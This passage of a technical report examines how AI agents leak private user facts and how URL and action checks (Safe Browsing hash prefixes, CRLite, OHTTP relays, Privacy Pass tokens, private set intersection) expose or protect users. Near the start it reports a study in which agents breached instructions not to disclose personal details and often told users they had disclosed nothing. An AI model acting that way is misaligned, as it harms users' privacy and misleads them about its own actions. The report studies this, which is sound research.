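where $S$ is the private fact, $O$ is the action the second site records, $V$ is everything else the site knows, and $I$ is the same measure that defines added exposure. In other words, the site can learn about the fact if the agent would tend to choose differently had the fact been different.

The test covered 20 kinds of private fact and six models over 9,760 sessions. In every session, agents were told not to tell any website about the user's personal details, but those that had read a fact still chose the matching option 61.1% of the time. They chose any given option only 1.2% of the time when they had read a different fact, so a general preference for certain options cannot explain the result. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent told the user that it had disclosed nothing.

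The rate depended heavily on the type of fact. Agents often revealed a user's occupation or subscription tier, but rarely revealed which health provider held the user's records. In that case, they entered the information by hand in 88.1% of sessions instead of choosing the provider. Agents might therefore expose the clinic user's provider less often than the average suggests, although the researchers used simple sites they had built themselves.

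In these tests, the page the agent requested revealed its choice to the second site. A service that checks full URLs could receive the same information. Hostnames alone would reveal the choice if each option had its own site, as the three clinics do, but not if all the options were on one site.

### Whether agents reveal more than people

Jeong and colleagues argue that agents are easier to profile than people because they visit many sites in quick succession for a single purpose. GPT Researcher contacted an average of 65 to 78 domains per prompt, depending on the set of prompts. But this study and those by Roh and colleagues and Shahriar and colleagues measured only agents, so it is still unknown whether an agent reveals more than a person would on the same task.

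In the table above, cutting the visible domains from about 70 to 14 lowered the goal score by only 0.045. The score fell much further at about seven domains, while a model rated the agent's reports just as useful. An agent could therefore visit far fewer sites without giving a worse answer, but the user would gain little privacy until it visited only a handful. Even that might not help the clinic user, whose task involves only three clinics, all suggesting the same purpose.

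Crichton and colleagues found that people who made more requests tended to be easier to identify, while those who visited a greater variety of sites were harder. A research agent makes many requests and visits a wide variety of sites, so this evidence doesn't settle whether its user would be easier or harder to recognise.

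## Local blocklists and hash prefixes

The checking service cannot make any of these inferences if it receives no queries, so the most private way to check is on the user's own machine, against a complete copy of the list. The clinic user's agent could check all three clinics this way, and the service would learn only that somebody had downloaded the list.

### Keeping the whole list on the user's machine

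A complete list takes up space. Google's Safe Browsing, which Chrome, Firefox and Safari use, lets software store lists of hash prefixes. Google's *Update Constraints* recommends a limit of 16,777,216 entries per list, or an eighth of that on phones. At the usual 4 bytes per entry, a list at the larger limit takes about 67 megabytes. Full 32-byte hashes would take eight times as much, or over 500 megabytes. Software that stores fewer entries will miss more dangerous sites.

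Complete hashes are practical for short lists. According to feeding.cloud.geek.nz's *How Safe Browsing works in Firefox*, Firefox stores them for its tracker-blocking lists, but the main Safe Browsing lists are too large and change too often to store this way.

Educated Guesswork argues for a middle course, in which browsers store hashes just long enough to make queries unnecessary. If a list has $2^{20}$ entries (about a million) and each stored hash has $b$ bits, the chance that a harmless address matches some entry by accident is

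$$\frac{2^{20}}{2^{b}} = 2^{-(b-20)}$$

With 4-byte (32-bit) prefixes, the chance of an accidental match is one in 4,096. That would cause too many false alarms, so the browser has to confirm each match with the server before it shows a warning. With 80 bits, accidental matches practically never happen, but an attacker could still create a malicious page whose hash matches an innocent site's, so that blocklisting the page would also block the site. The post therefore suggests 128 bits, which should make such a match take too much computation to find.

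The browser could then check every page without contacting anybody, and the user wouldn't have to trust the service or a relay. The post estimates that updates would need at most about four times as much data. Storage could grow more. In *A Privacy Analysis of Google and Yandex Safe Browsing*, Gerbet, Kumar and Lauradoux (2015) tested ways of storing roughly 630,000 entries. Compressed 32-bit prefixes took 1.3 megabytes and compressed 128-bit hashes took 8.9 megabytes, nearly seven times as much, because compression saved about the same number of megabytes at either length.

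A fully local list would also make mistakes last longer, because a harmless site listed by accident would stay blocked until the next update. At present, Google can correct such an error at once by leaving the site out of its reply when browsers request confirmation.

Update delays matter more for new threats. Google's *Migration From V4* reports that software using the previous version of Safe Browsing typically took 20 to 50 minutes to get the newest lists. Google attributes 25–30% of missed phishing protection to such delays, so fresher lists would not have prevented most of the misses.

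Anyone who holds the list can also study it. An attacker could check whether a particular site is on it and abandon the site as soon as it appears. Hashing the entries does little to keep a short list secret. Gerbet and colleagues describe a German agency that distributed its list of about 3,000 web addresses it considered unsuitable for minors only as hashes, and hackers recovered 99% of the addresses.

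The researchers had less success with Google's much longer lists. They compared the prefixes with about 107 million registered domain names and found matches for 20% of the malware list and 2.5% of the phishing list. Even the 2.5% probably overstates what they recovered, because chance alone would produce about 7,800 matches with a list of that size, and they found 7,858.

### From online certificate checks to downloaded lists

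Browsers have replaced one outside check with a local list. When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate, a signed document that confirms its identity. The authority that issued the certificate can revoke it early, so the browser needs to check that it is still valid. Under the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser asked the authority about each certificate when a site presented it. Mozilla's *CRLite* describes this as a privacy leak because the request revealed which domain the user was about to visit. Browsers usually sent the request unencrypted, so anyone watching the connection could read it too.

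With CRLite, Firefox instead downloads a compact record of all the revoked certificates that appear in public logs, updates it every 12 hours, and checks certificates on the user's machine. Mozilla turned CRLite on for all desktop users in Firefox 137 and announced in 2025 that Firefox 142 would stop using OCSP for domain-validated certificates, the basic type. Privacy may not have been the only reason for the timing. Ristić (2025), in *Mozilla Fixes Certificate Revocation Checking*, suggests that Mozilla may have finished the work because Let's Encrypt, which issues the most certificates, planned to stop supporting OCSP in May of that year.

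The main obstacle had been size. Certificate authorities' revocation lists total 300 megabytes, and Mozilla's first design for CRLite still needed too much bandwidth. Mozilla then developed a more compact data structure, which reduced the download to an average of 300 kilobytes a day. The list Chrome downloaded each day was twice that size and covered only about 1% of revocations.

CRLite also saved time, whereas most ways of hiding a query add delay. As its share of Firefox's revocation checks rose from zero to 80%, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds.

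URL checks can't copy this design directly. CRLite doesn't cover certificates missing from the public logs, as Insufficient Coffee (2020) explained when Mozilla was still testing it. Mozilla can work from the certificates in those logs, but nobody has a list of every URL. An update every 12 hours would also miss most phishing sites, many of which disappear within ten minutes. A hostname blocklist like the one Claude Code consults might suit this design better, depending on how many names it holds and how quickly they change.

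### How a hash-prefix check works

Safe Browsing combines a local list of short prefixes with occasional queries to a server. The steps below follow its older design, which version 5 still offers as an option. Suppose the clinic user's agent wants to open this page, and its software checks the address with Safe Browsing:

`https://www.clinic.example/treatments/prices.html?currency=eur#top`

1. The software converts the URL to a standard, or canonical, form, so that different spellings of the same address give the same hash. Here it removes "#top", which only marks a place on the page.

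2. It discards "https://" and forms shorter variants of the address. Google's *URLs and Hashing* allows up to five versions of the hostname and six of the path, which makes at most 30 combinations. This address gives eight:

```
www.clinic.example/treatments/prices.html?currency=eur
www.clinic.example/treatments/prices.html
www.clinic.example/treatments/
www.clinic.example/
clinic.example/treatments/prices.html?currency=eur
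clinic.example/treatments/prices.html
clinic.example/treatments/
clinic.example/
```

3. It hashes each variant with SHA-256 and takes the first 4 bytes of each hash.

4. It looks for these prefixes in the local list. If none of them is there, it treats the page as safe and sends nothing. Google (2022) reported that this happened for more than 99% of the URLs that Chrome checked.

5. If any prefixes match, the software sends those prefixes to the server.

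6. The server returns the full hashes of all the list entries that begin with them.

7. The software compares these with the full hashes it computed in step 3. If any are identical, it warns the user or blocks the page.

The variants are necessary because an attacker can create new addresses on a site faster than Google can list them. They let Google list the whole site or one folder instead.

Google illustrates the last few steps with a made-up address, evil.example.com/blah, and uses prefixes of 2 bytes instead of 4 to keep the example readable.

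| Variant | Its full hash | Prefix on the local list? | Full hash the server returns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| evil.example.com/ | 1a02…28 | Yes | 1a02…28 | Dangerous |
| evil.example.com/blah | bb90…9f | Yes | bb90…ce | Accidental match |
| example.com/blah | bac8…fa | Yes | bac8…01 | Accidental match |
| example.com/ | 7a9e…67 | No | None, as the browser did not ask | No match |

In this example, the server receives three prefixes, only one of which belongs to a dangerous entry. Accidental matches are much rarer in practice, but each one sends Google information about a harmless page.

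The Russian company Yandex runs a near copy of this system. Yandex's *URL and hashing* allows prefixes of 4 to 32 bytes, while Google requires exactly 4 bytes in a query and warns that sending more would compromise the user's privacy.

### How many URLs share a prefix

With a trillion URLs, as in the earlier example, about 230 would share each 4-byte prefix. Gerbet and colleagues used Google's 2013 figure of 60 trillion known URLs, which raises the average to

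$$\frac{60 \times 10^{12}}{2^{32}} \approx 14{,}000$$

They calculated that the most common prefix would match at most 14,757 URLs, which is the best case for the user. Hashing spreads URLs so evenly that even the least common prefix should match about 13,000. With 8-byte prefixes, at most two URLs would share a prefix, which explains Google's warning about longer prefixes.

For the 271 million domain names that existed in 2013, the average is

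$$\frac{271 \times 10^{6}}{2^{32}} \approx 0.06$$

About 94% of domains would therefore have a prefix that no other domain shares. If the server's operator knew that a prefix came from a bare domain name, such as clinic.example, they could nearly always identify the domain.

The server can't determine this from the prefix, because about 14,000 longer URLs also share it. Gerbet and colleagues therefore conclude that a provider can't reconstruct someone's browsing history from only one prefix per URL. But the bare domain will often be the best guess, because it is a variant of every page's URL on the site, so visiting any of them can produce its prefix.

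### Why several prefixes undo the protection

Suppose the server receives two prefixes from the same check, one for the clinic's price list and one for its domain. The chance that an unrelated URL would produce both is one in $2^{64}$, so even among 60 trillion URLs, the expected number of accidental matches is about 0.000003. Nearly all URLs that match both prefixes must therefore be on the clinic's own site. A provider that has indexed the site can identify the clinic, though not necessarily the page.

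Whether the service can identify the page depends on which prefixes it receives. The prefixes for clinic.example/ and clinic.example/treatments/ match every page in the treatments folder. The prefixes for clinic.example/ and the price list's own address match only the price list, unless other pages on the site have variants that include that address.

Gerbet and colleagues examined how often such confusion is possible, using pages that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, had collected by April 2015 from a million popular domains and a million random ones. On about 60% of the popular domains and 56% of the random ones, no two URLs could be confused in this way, so two prefixes were enough to identify a page.

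These percentages overstate the danger somewhat. The archive held only one page for 61% of the random domains, and on a site with one page, identifying the page reveals little more than identifying the domain. The archive is also incomplete, and the provider could have confused some of the missing pages with the archived ones. But the provider can recognise the domain even when it can't identify the page, and for the clinic user, the choice of clinic may be the main secret.

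Under the older design, the software sent several prefixes for a URL only if several variants of that URL matched the local list. A provider can have a good reason to list more than one variant, for example to block two folders on a site without blocking the rest. When the researchers tested popular addresses, they found 27 that matched two entries in Google's lists and 1,352 that matched two in Yandex's. Some of the Yandex matches were on pornographic sites, so Yandex could have learned about users' sexual interests.

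### Planted entries and orphan prefixes

The provider decides what goes on the list, and so which pages cause the software to send a query. If it added a harmless clinic's page, visiting that page would trigger a query, but the server could leave the page out of its reply so that the user saw no warning. Gerbet and colleagues note that a government could also force a provider to add entries.

A user can't easily detect this, since the downloaded list contains prefixes, not addresses. The researchers looked for one possible sign, which they called orphans, meaning prefixes on the downloaded list for which the server has no full hash. An orphan causes queries but can't confirm that any page is dangerous.

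| List | Prefixes | Orphans |
|---|---|---|
| Google, malware | 317,807 | 36 |
| Google, phishing | 312,621 | 123 |
| Yandex, malware | 283,211 | 4,184 |
| Yandex, phishing | 31,593 | 31,325 |
| Yandex, text-message fraud | 10,609 | 10,162 |
| Yandex, shocking content | 209 | 209 |

None of the popular addresses they tested matched a Google orphan, but 271 matched one of Yandex's.

Gerbet and colleagues offer three explanations for the orphans. A delay or programming error could have left the two sets of data out of sync, which seems plausible for Google because it had few orphans. The provider could have added meaningless prefixes to confuse people trying to reconstruct the list. Or it could have tampered with the list to watch certain pages. The orphans show that browsers will accept any prefix the provider supplies and send queries about it. They are not evidence of surveillance, because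 the researchers could not tell which explanation applied to Yandex.

### Decoy queries

Mozilla's *Add noise to gethash requests* records how developers tried to hide the real prefix in Firefox 3's queries. Each query would also contain four other prefixes from the local list, so the server could not reliably tell which of the five had caused the query.

The first version chose the extra prefixes at random, which slowed list updates by 50–70% and made the stored file 30–40% larger. The developers instead used prefixes stored next to the real one. They accepted that this was less random, since the same neighbours would usually appear together.

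Four decoys raise the number of candidate URLs for a single prefix from about 14,000 to about 70,000. They don't help when a query contains two real prefixes from the same URL because, as Gerbet and colleagues point out, two particular prefixes will almost never appear together as decoys. If the query contains the prefixes for both the clinic's domain and its price list, the server can conclude that somebody opened the price list and ignore the other prefixes.

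The researchers suggested sending one prefix at a time, starting with the domain. If the server confirmed that the whole domain was dangerous, the browser would show a warning and stop. It would send the other prefixes only if it needed them and the site had other pages that could be confused with the one the user wanted. The provider would then learn the domain but not the page, so it could tell which clinic's site the clinic user was visiting but not which treatment they were reading about.

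### Version 5 and checking by default

The older design treats a page as safe unless it matches the local list. Version 5 of Safe Browsing also lets software check every page with the server unless the page is on a list of sites that are probably safe. Google's *Overview* calls this a move from "allow-by-default" to "check-by-default". Chrome made the switch for ordinary users in March 2024, as Google's *Real-time, privacy-preserving URL protection* (2024) announced.

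Google offers developers three modes. *Local List Mode* keeps the older behaviour. *Real Time Mode* adds a downloaded list of probably safe sites, called the Global Cache. *No Storage Real Time Mode* is for software that can't keep a local database. The table applies when the developer uses hash prefixes rather than whole URLs.

| | Local list | Real-time | No-storage real-time |
|---|---|---|---|
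| Lists on the user's machine | Dangerous sites | Dangerous sites and probably safe ones | None |
| Pages that cause a query | Those that match the list of dangerous sites | Those missing from the Global Cache, plus any in it that match the list of dangerous sites | All |
| Prefixes in the query | Matching variants only | All variants of a page missing from the Global Cache | All variants |
| If the server can't be reached | Treats the page as safe | Falls back on the local list | Treats the page as safe |

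In every mode, the software can reuse recent answers from the server. Google's *How To Guides* gives missed protection as a drawback of the local-list mode, and slower checks and more network traffic as drawbacks of the no-storage mode. It does not mention privacy as a drawback of any mode, although the modes differ greatly in how much they send to the server.

In local-list mode, most harmless pages cause no query. An Educated Guesswork post put the list at about three million entries in 2022, so roughly one random hash in 1,400 would match it. A browser usually checks several variants of each address, and the post estimates that one URL in every 200 to 400 would cause a query. Dividing 1,400 by eight gives a slightly higher rate, about one in 175, for an address with eight variants.

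A longer list protects users better but also causes more queries. Google recommends a limit of 16,777,216 entries. With a list that long, one random hash in 256 would match an entry, and an address with eight variants would cause a query about one time in 32.

The difference between the modes is large for the clinic user. If the agent opened ten pages with eight variants each, it would produce up to 80 prefixes. In local-list mode, with a list of three million, the chance that Google received any of them would be only about 6%. In real-time mode, Google could receive all 80 if the clinics' sites were missing from the Global Cache, as small sites may well be.

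Real-time mode also makes the problem of several prefixes routine. In 2015 it arose only when a page matched more than one entry on the list. Now a page missing from the Global Cache normally produces prefixes for both its full address and its domain, a combination that often identifies the page. A dishonest provider would receive these prefixes without having to plant an entry for the clinic.

A page keeps some protection if Google does not already know its address. For example, Google could not match the prefix of a private booking link to the link itself, but it could still recognise the clinic's domain.

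Google allows software to send the prefixes in separate requests or to add decoys, up to a total of 30 prefixes per request. Separate requests help only if the server can't tell that they belong together. Decoys have the same weakness here as in Firefox, and an address with 30 variants would leave no room for decoys.

Hash prefixes therefore do little to hide the page in real-time mode, so the user's privacy depends mainly on hiding who sent them. Chrome does this by sending the prefixes through a relay. Google says Chrome temporarily goes back to the local list if the real-time check repeatedly fails or a company's network blocks the relay. Users then keep some protection without sending their queries directly to Google.

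Version 5 also removes a field that described the state of the user's local database. Cryptography Engineering's *Dear Apple Safe Browsing might not be that safe* (2019) had listed database state and the network address as identifying information that Google received with each request.

Unlike Chrome, Firefox uses local-list mode. Mozilla's *Firefox Security Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025) reported that a test version of Firefox supported the new protocol, because Google was about to shut down the version 4 servers. *Firefox Release Notes* (2026) announced in January that Firefox 147 was moving to local-list mode, and *Enable SafeBrowsing V5* applied the change to both computers and Android phones. Firefox therefore sends Google far fewer prefixes than Chrome does, but it can miss a dangerous site that appeared after its list was last updated.

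### Google's claim of confidentiality

Google lists "URL Confidentiality" as an advantage of sending hash prefixes because a request contains only 4 bytes of each hash. An earlier Chrome privacy notice, which Gerbet and colleagues quote, made a stronger claim: "Google cannot determine the real URL from this information." Their calculations support that claim when Google receives one prefix but contradict it for many pages when Google receives two.

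Trail of Bits' *How safe browsing fails to protect user privacy* argues against using k-anonymity to measure privacy. A prefix may match thousands of URLs, but k-anonymity doesn't account for what a provider can learn by comparing queries. In the post's hypothetical example, Amazon's home page and shopping-cart page both share prefixes with malicious sites. If somebody opened one after the other, Google would receive both prefixes and could reasonably infer that the person was shopping on Amazon.

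Under the older design, this example requires both pages to match by accident. If each has a one in 1,400 chance of doing so, both would match about once in two million cases. In real-time mode, the pages only have to be missing from the Global Cache, although Amazon's are probably in it.

Cryptography Engineering accepts that the prefix system was much better than sending whole URLs, but says it was only meant to reduce the quality of the data that providers collect. A dishonest provider that can link queries will gradually learn more about someone who visits many related sites. The post says that privacy experts largely accepted this risk with Google because they thought Google was unlikely to exploit the data. The post responded to news that Apple had begun using the Chinese company Tencent for some Safe Browsing checks, apparently for users in China, without making this clear to them.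 Users of AI agents could face a similar problem, since the operator chooses the checking service and may not tell them which one.

Google has said that it uses Safe Browsing data only to detect malicious activity, according to feeding.cloud.geek.nz. None of these critics reports catching Google using prefixes to track people. They object that users have to rely on Google's promise, because the prefixes alone don't prevent tracking.

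The critics wrote between 2015 and 2022, before Chrome introduced the relay that Google now bases its privacy claim on. An independent relay addresses much of the criticism about linking queries to a person, but Google may still be able to work out which page someone visited.

The relay is also optional for other developers, even though Google advertises that the prefix method keeps URLs confidential with or without it. An agent's software could use real-time mode without the relay, and Google would then receive the prefixes for each unfamiliar page together with a network address.

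## Relays that hide who is asking

A relay hides the user's network address from the checking service but leaves the query readable, so the service still learns that somebody asked about a certain clinic. The relay is meant to keep the service from learning who asked, or whether two queries came from the same user. If the service can't link the queries about three clinics and an employer, it can't combine them to infer one person's purpose.

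### How Oblivious HTTP works

An ordinary proxy also hides the user's address, but it can read any requests that the user's software sends unencrypted. If the software opens an encrypted connection through the proxy, the server knows that everything on that connection comes from one client. The software could avoid this by opening a new connection for every request, but that is slow. In *Oblivious HTTP*, Thomson and Wood address these problems with a protocol, OHTTP, that encrypts each request separately, so that the relay can send requests from many users over a single connection.

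Chrome's real-time Safe Browsing checks use OHTTP, with Fastly as the relay. 9to5Google lists the stages of a check, which fit the protocol as follows:

1. Chrome obtains Google's public key. Anyone can use this key to encrypt a message, but only Google can decrypt the result.

2. The user opens a page that is not in Chrome's cache of safe sites. Chrome computes the page's hash prefixes and puts them in a request.

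3. Chrome encrypts the request with Google's public key and some fresh random data, and sends it to Fastly. Without fresh data each time, somebody could link the requests.

4. Fastly removes the user's address and other identifying details, such as the browser version, and forwards the encrypted request to Google among those of other users.

5. Google decrypts the request, looks up the prefixes and encrypts the reply so that only the copy of Chrome that asked can read it.

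6. Fastly passes the reply back. Chrome decrypts it and compares the hashes with those of the page.

| Party | User's address | Hash prefixes | Time and size of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | No | Yes | Yes, as it arrives from Fastly |
| Someone watching the user's connection | Yes | No | Yes |

Fastly could refuse to forward a request or send it twice, but it can't read or alter one.

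The extra step takes time. In 2024 Google was adding a way for Chrome to load a page while the check was still running. This is reasonable for phishing, where the harm comes from a person trusting the page. An agent couldn't safely do the same, because the request alone can leak the user's details.

### If the relay and the service cooperate

*SCT Auditing*, Heimberger's talk about checking website certificates privately, names two problems with relays: traffic analysis and the assumption that the relay and the service don't collude. If Fastly and Google compared records, they could match users' addresses to hash prefixes. Kühlewind and colleagues say that no protocol can currently guarantee that two parties aren't colluding. Even if the companies didn't collude, a third party that obtained data from both could combine it.

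Kühlewind and colleagues suggest contracts that forbid logging and sharing, audits to enforce them, and extra relays so that more parties would have to collude. Bertola (2022), in *Possible IAB Adoption of draft-kpw-iab-privacy-partitioning*, objected to an early draft of this advice. He pointed out that the contract may be between the same two companies that must not collude, and that the browser or device maker, not the user, chooses the relay. He also argued that adding relays gives more companies a chance to collect data. Kühlewind had replied that a user might have a contract with the relay, for example if their internet provider ran it, and that each party receives only part of the information.

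Chrome's arrangement fits Bertola's description, since Fastly calls Google one of its relay customers. This doesn't show that Fastly shares anything, and a relay company that did so would risk its business. But Chrome's users depend on an agreement that they didn't make and can't inspect. Other developers can choose their own relay for Safe Browsing, according to Google's *Safe Browsing Oblivious HTTP Gateway API*, although the relay must authenticate itself to Google. An agent's operator would probably choose both the relay and the checking service.

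### How a service can still link queries

Educated Guesswork gives the example of one user's three queries, about a code repository, a personal site and an Instagram profile. If an ordinary proxy carries all three over one connection, the server can still link them. With OHTTP, they arrive separately, mixed in with other users' queries.

The addresses of the repository and the personal site still contain a username. Suppose the clinic user's agent opens the user's page in the employer's staff directory to find out who should get the letter, and the page's address ends in the user's name. A service that receives full URLs can read the name even if the request comes through a relay. One that receives only hash prefixes can recognise the page if it already knows the address, which is likely for a public directory but not for one that requires a login.

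This query alone would not show that the person named sent it, since a colleague could have opened the same page. Timing could help identify the sender by linking the query to others from the same task. If a small checking service receives about one query a minute through its relay, and queries about three clinics and the directory page arrive within ten seconds, they almost certainly come from the same task. Chrome's traffic is heavy enough to make such bursts much harder to spot, but queries about three clinics that offer the same uncommon treatment might still stand out.

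Thomson and Wood suggest that a relay could delay requests to mix them more thoroughly, if users know about it. This would suit software that reports usage statistics better than it would suit an agent, which has to wait for each answer. Software can also pad its requests so that their sizes reveal less, or generate fake traffic, but Kühlewind and colleagues note that these defences can use a lot of resources and that developers typically don't use them.

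A busy relay protects privacy with the least overhead, because each request is hidden among more others. As Kühlewind and colleagues acknowledge, this favours a few large relays. A new checking service with few customers would offer weak protection even if it followed the protocol perfectly.

A dishonest service could also give one user a public key that nobody else has and then recognise every request that uses it. Google says it gives everyone the same key, and developers can test this by requesting the key under different account credentials or none. Google also recommends that software makers fetch the key once a day and distribute it to all their users, which would make it hard to single anyone out.

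A relay also doesn't stop the service from identifying a page from several hash prefixes sent in the same request, and Google's sample code sends two. If software sent each prefix in its own OHTTP request, the service would have to rely on timing to match them, but an address with eight variants could then need eight requests.

### Limiting abuse without addresses

Services commonly use network addresses to slow down or block clients that send too many requests. Behind a relay, every request comes from the relay's address, so the service can't use addresses to single out one client. AI agents cause a similar problem even without a relay. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains that many users of an AI platform share a small range of addresses and identical software, so a website that blocks one attacker may also block honest users.

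The relay can enforce limits itself, since it knows the users' addresses. Thomson and Wood allow this but warn that it can reveal information. If the relay blocks abusive users, the service learns that everyone else is not abusive, which shrinks the anonymity set. If the relay acts on the service's complaints about particular requests, it could expose who sent them.

Another option is to give each user a limited supply of anonymous tokens, one of which must accompany each request. Davidson, Iyengar and Wood (2024), in *The Privacy Pass Architecture*, describe a general system for this and mention subscribers to an OHTTP service as one possible use. In the version that Cloudflare describes, a user obtains and spends a token in four steps:

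1. The user logs in to a party called the attester, which confirms that they are entitled to a token. For agents, Cloudflare proposes that the AI platform do this and allow each user, for example, 100 tokens an hour.

2. The user's software picks a random value $k$, disguises it and sends it to an issuer.

3. The issuer signs the disguised value without learning $k$. The software removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature $\sigma$ on $k$.

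4. The software later attaches the pair $(k, \sigma)$ to a request. The service checks the signature and confirms that nobody has used $k$ before.

The issuer never saw $k$, so it can't tell which user received that token, even if it also runs the checking service. Davidson and colleagues caution that a company with both roles could still match users by address or timing, such as when a user collects a token and spends it a moment later. Collecting tokens in advance and spending them through a relay reduces this risk.

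Tokens take computing time to issue and check. Cloudflare measured four schemes. Blind RSA, the most widely used, and VOPRF produce single-use tokens. ARC and ACT are newer designs in which one credential covers many requests. Multiplying Cloudflare's figures gives the server's time for 1,000 requests:

| Scheme | Issuing | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind RSA | 2,690 ms | 37 ms | 2,727 ms |
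| VOPRF | 99 ms | 57 ms | 156 ms |
| ARC | 1.3 ms | 740 ms | 741 ms |
| ACT | 0.3 ms | 1,785 ms | 1,785 ms |

Blind RSA also requires about half a kilobyte of extra data to issue each token, but anyone can check a token with the issuer's public key, while checking tokens from the other three requires the secret key.

Educated Guesswork argues that tokens are probably not worthwhile for URL lookups. Answering a lookup takes so little compute that checking a signature first may take more than serving the occasional abuser. This argument doesn't apply to remote classifiers, which have to run a model for each request. Even ACT's 1.8 milliseconds per check would probably add little to that.

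Tokens also have drawbacks that faster computers won't remove. A service that detects an attack can refuse the offending request, but it can't cancel the attacker's remaining Blind RSA or VOPRF tokens. ACT partly solves this, because the service reissues the credential after each request and can decline to do so. However, this means a user can't send several requests at once with the same credential. Users can also pool their tokens so that one of them can exceed the limit, which Davidson and colleagues call a hoarding attack.

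Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a similar system for bots that visit websites. They say it can limit how many requests each bot makes, but acknowledge that it does not support auditing a bot's behaviour or keeping a list of banned bots, since both require the site to identify each bot.

Someone must also decide who gets tokens. A service that trusts only a few attesters to vouch for users may shut out people without a suitable account or device, but the more attesters it accepts, the less a token proves. Mozilla's *CAPTCHA successor Privacy Pass has no easy answers for online abuse* describes a direct tension between privacy and open participation, and concludes that a technical solution like Privacy Pass won't solve abuse. Deciding who gets tokens is less of an obstacle for a commercial checking service, whose customers already have accounts.

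Single-use tokens are well established. sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) reports that Cloudflare uses billions of Privacy Pass tokens a day, but it lists ARC and ACT as drafts.

### When the request identifies the customer

A relay removes identifying details from the outside of a request. It can't remove anything from the encrypted part, and many services require an API key there, a code that tells them which customer is asking. Google's own sample code for OHTTP puts an API key inside the encrypted request. How much the relay still hides depends on who shares the identifier:

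| Identifier in the request | What the service can tell | What the relay still hides |
|---|---|---|
| A key shared by every copy of a program | Which program asked | Which user asked, and which queries belong together |
| A key for each business customer | Which company's agent asked | Which of that company's users asked |
| A conversation identifier | Which queries belong to one task | The user's address |
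| A user identifier | Who asked, across all tasks | Only the user's address |

A browser used by millions can rely on the first arrangement, but a company that sells an agent may have to accept the second. Google's *Safe Browsing API* restricts that service to non-commercial use and directs businesses to Web Risk. Google Cloud's *Detect malicious URLs with Web Risk* tells developers to set up authentication through a Google Cloud project. According to LevelBlue's *Setting Up Google API keys for Safe Browsing support in WebMarshal*, instructions for a web-filtering product, Google's terms require each customer to use its own key for Web Risk. If the customer is a firm with ten employees, Google can tell from the key alone that a query came from one of those ten people.

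A relay is most useful when the queries come from software on the user's own computer. If the operator's servers send the queries for all users, the checking service never receives the users' addresses, and a relay would hide only the operator's. An API key would reveal the operator anyway, so the relay would add very little.

Classifier calls often include the identifiers in the last two rows. Copilot Studio's conversation identifier, for example, would link every check on the clinic task even if the calls went through a relay.

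A service can replace account names with anonymous credentials. sysdesign-wiki quotes a 2025 Meta post about WhatsApp's Private Processing, which uses AI on private messages. The system sends requests through an independent relay and uses anonymous credentials to confirm that they come from legitimate users without identifying them. A checking service could adopt the same design, but it would still have to read the action it was judging, which can identify the user, as the clinic user's letter does by ending with the user's name.

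## Private set intersection

Private set intersection (PSI) lets an agent's software check a hostname against a service's list without the service being able to read the hostname or the software being able to read the list. The service may still know exactly whose agent is asking. A relay hides that information but leaves the query readable.

### What PSI reveals, and to whom

In the general problem, one party holds a set $X$ and the other a set $Y$. They exchange messages until one of them, the receiver, learns $X \cap Y$, the items in both sets. Neither party learns anything else about the other's set, except usually its size. In a lookup, $X$ is the service's list and $Y$ contains one item, such as a clinic's hostname, so the result is a yes or no.

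| Variant | What the receiver learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PSI | The matching items | A messaging app finds out which of a user's contacts have accounts |
| Private set membership | Yes or no for one item | A browser checks one password |
| PSI-cardinality | Only the number of matches | A phone counts its owner's contacts with infected people |
| PSI with associated data | Data that the other party attached to the matching items | A server receives a small copy of each matching photo |
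| Threshold PSI | The attached data, but only if there are enough matches | Apple's 2021 proposal |

Which party receives the result matters as much as the kind of result. If the user's software receives it, the service doesn't learn whether the hostname was on its list. If the service receives it, the service learns about the user's matches, and the user may learn nothing.

### A lookup in a list of three hostnames

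A simple way to build PSI uses an oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF), a keyed scrambling of the client's input that the server computes without seeing the input. In the version that Li, Pal and colleagues (2019), in *Protocols for Checking Compromised Credentials*, describe, the scrambled value of an item $x$ is

$$F_\kappa(x) = H(x)^\kappa$$

where $H$ is a hash function and $\kappa$ is the server's secret key. The client can hide its item because the order of two exponents makes no difference: $(h^r)^\kappa = (h^\kappa)^r$.

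Real systems do this with points on an elliptic curve. The example below uses remainders after division by 47, so that anyone can check it with a calculator. The server's key is $\kappa = 5$, and its list has three entries:

| Blocked hostname | Hash $h$ | Scrambled value, $h^5$ mod 47 |
|---|---|---|
| fake-bank.example | 9 | 17 |
| free-prizes.example | 25 | 12 |
| cheap-pills.example | 21 | 36 |

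1. The server sends the client the scrambled values 17, 12 and 36, without the hostnames or hashes.

2. The client's software hashes clinic.example and gets 7. It picks a random number, $r = 3$, computes $7^3$ mod 47 = 14, and sends 14 to the server.

3. The server applies its key, $14^5$ mod 47 = 3, and returns 3.

4. The software removes its random number by raising 3 to the power $1/r$. In this group of numbers, $1/3$ is 8, so the result is $3^8$ mod 47 = 28. This equals $7^5$ mod 47, the scrambled value of clinic.example.

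5. The value 28 isn't among 17, 12 and 36, so the clinic isn't on the list. If the software had asked about free-prizes.example, it would have ended up with 12 and found a match.

The server received only the number 14, which doesn't reveal the hostname, because the clinic's hash gives 14 when $r = 3$ and the hash of free-prizes.example gives 14 when $r = 2$. The client can't turn 17, 12 and 36 back into hashes without the key. With numbers this small, it could find the key by trying every possible key, but real keys are more than 200 bits long. Messenger's link checks also use an OPRF.

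### When the list has to stay secret

PSI is worth using only if the client must not read the list. In the protocol above, the client downloads one value for every entry. At 29 bytes each, the size Google used for passwords, a blocklist of 16,777,216 entries would take 487 megabytes, about as much as the plain hashes. If the list can be public, the client might as well download the hashes and check against them locally.

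PSI provides more protection than a list of dangerous URLs needs, because that list needn't be secret, and it doesn't make the list smaller or more up to date. It suits lists whose contents could be used to do harm, such as stolen passwords. Private information retrieval also hides the client's query, but it doesn't guarantee that the rest of the list stays hidden from the client.

PSI also can't replace a remote classifier. It finds only items that exactly match an entry on a list, and no list could contain every letter that the clinic user's agent shouldn't send.

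### Checking for stolen passwords

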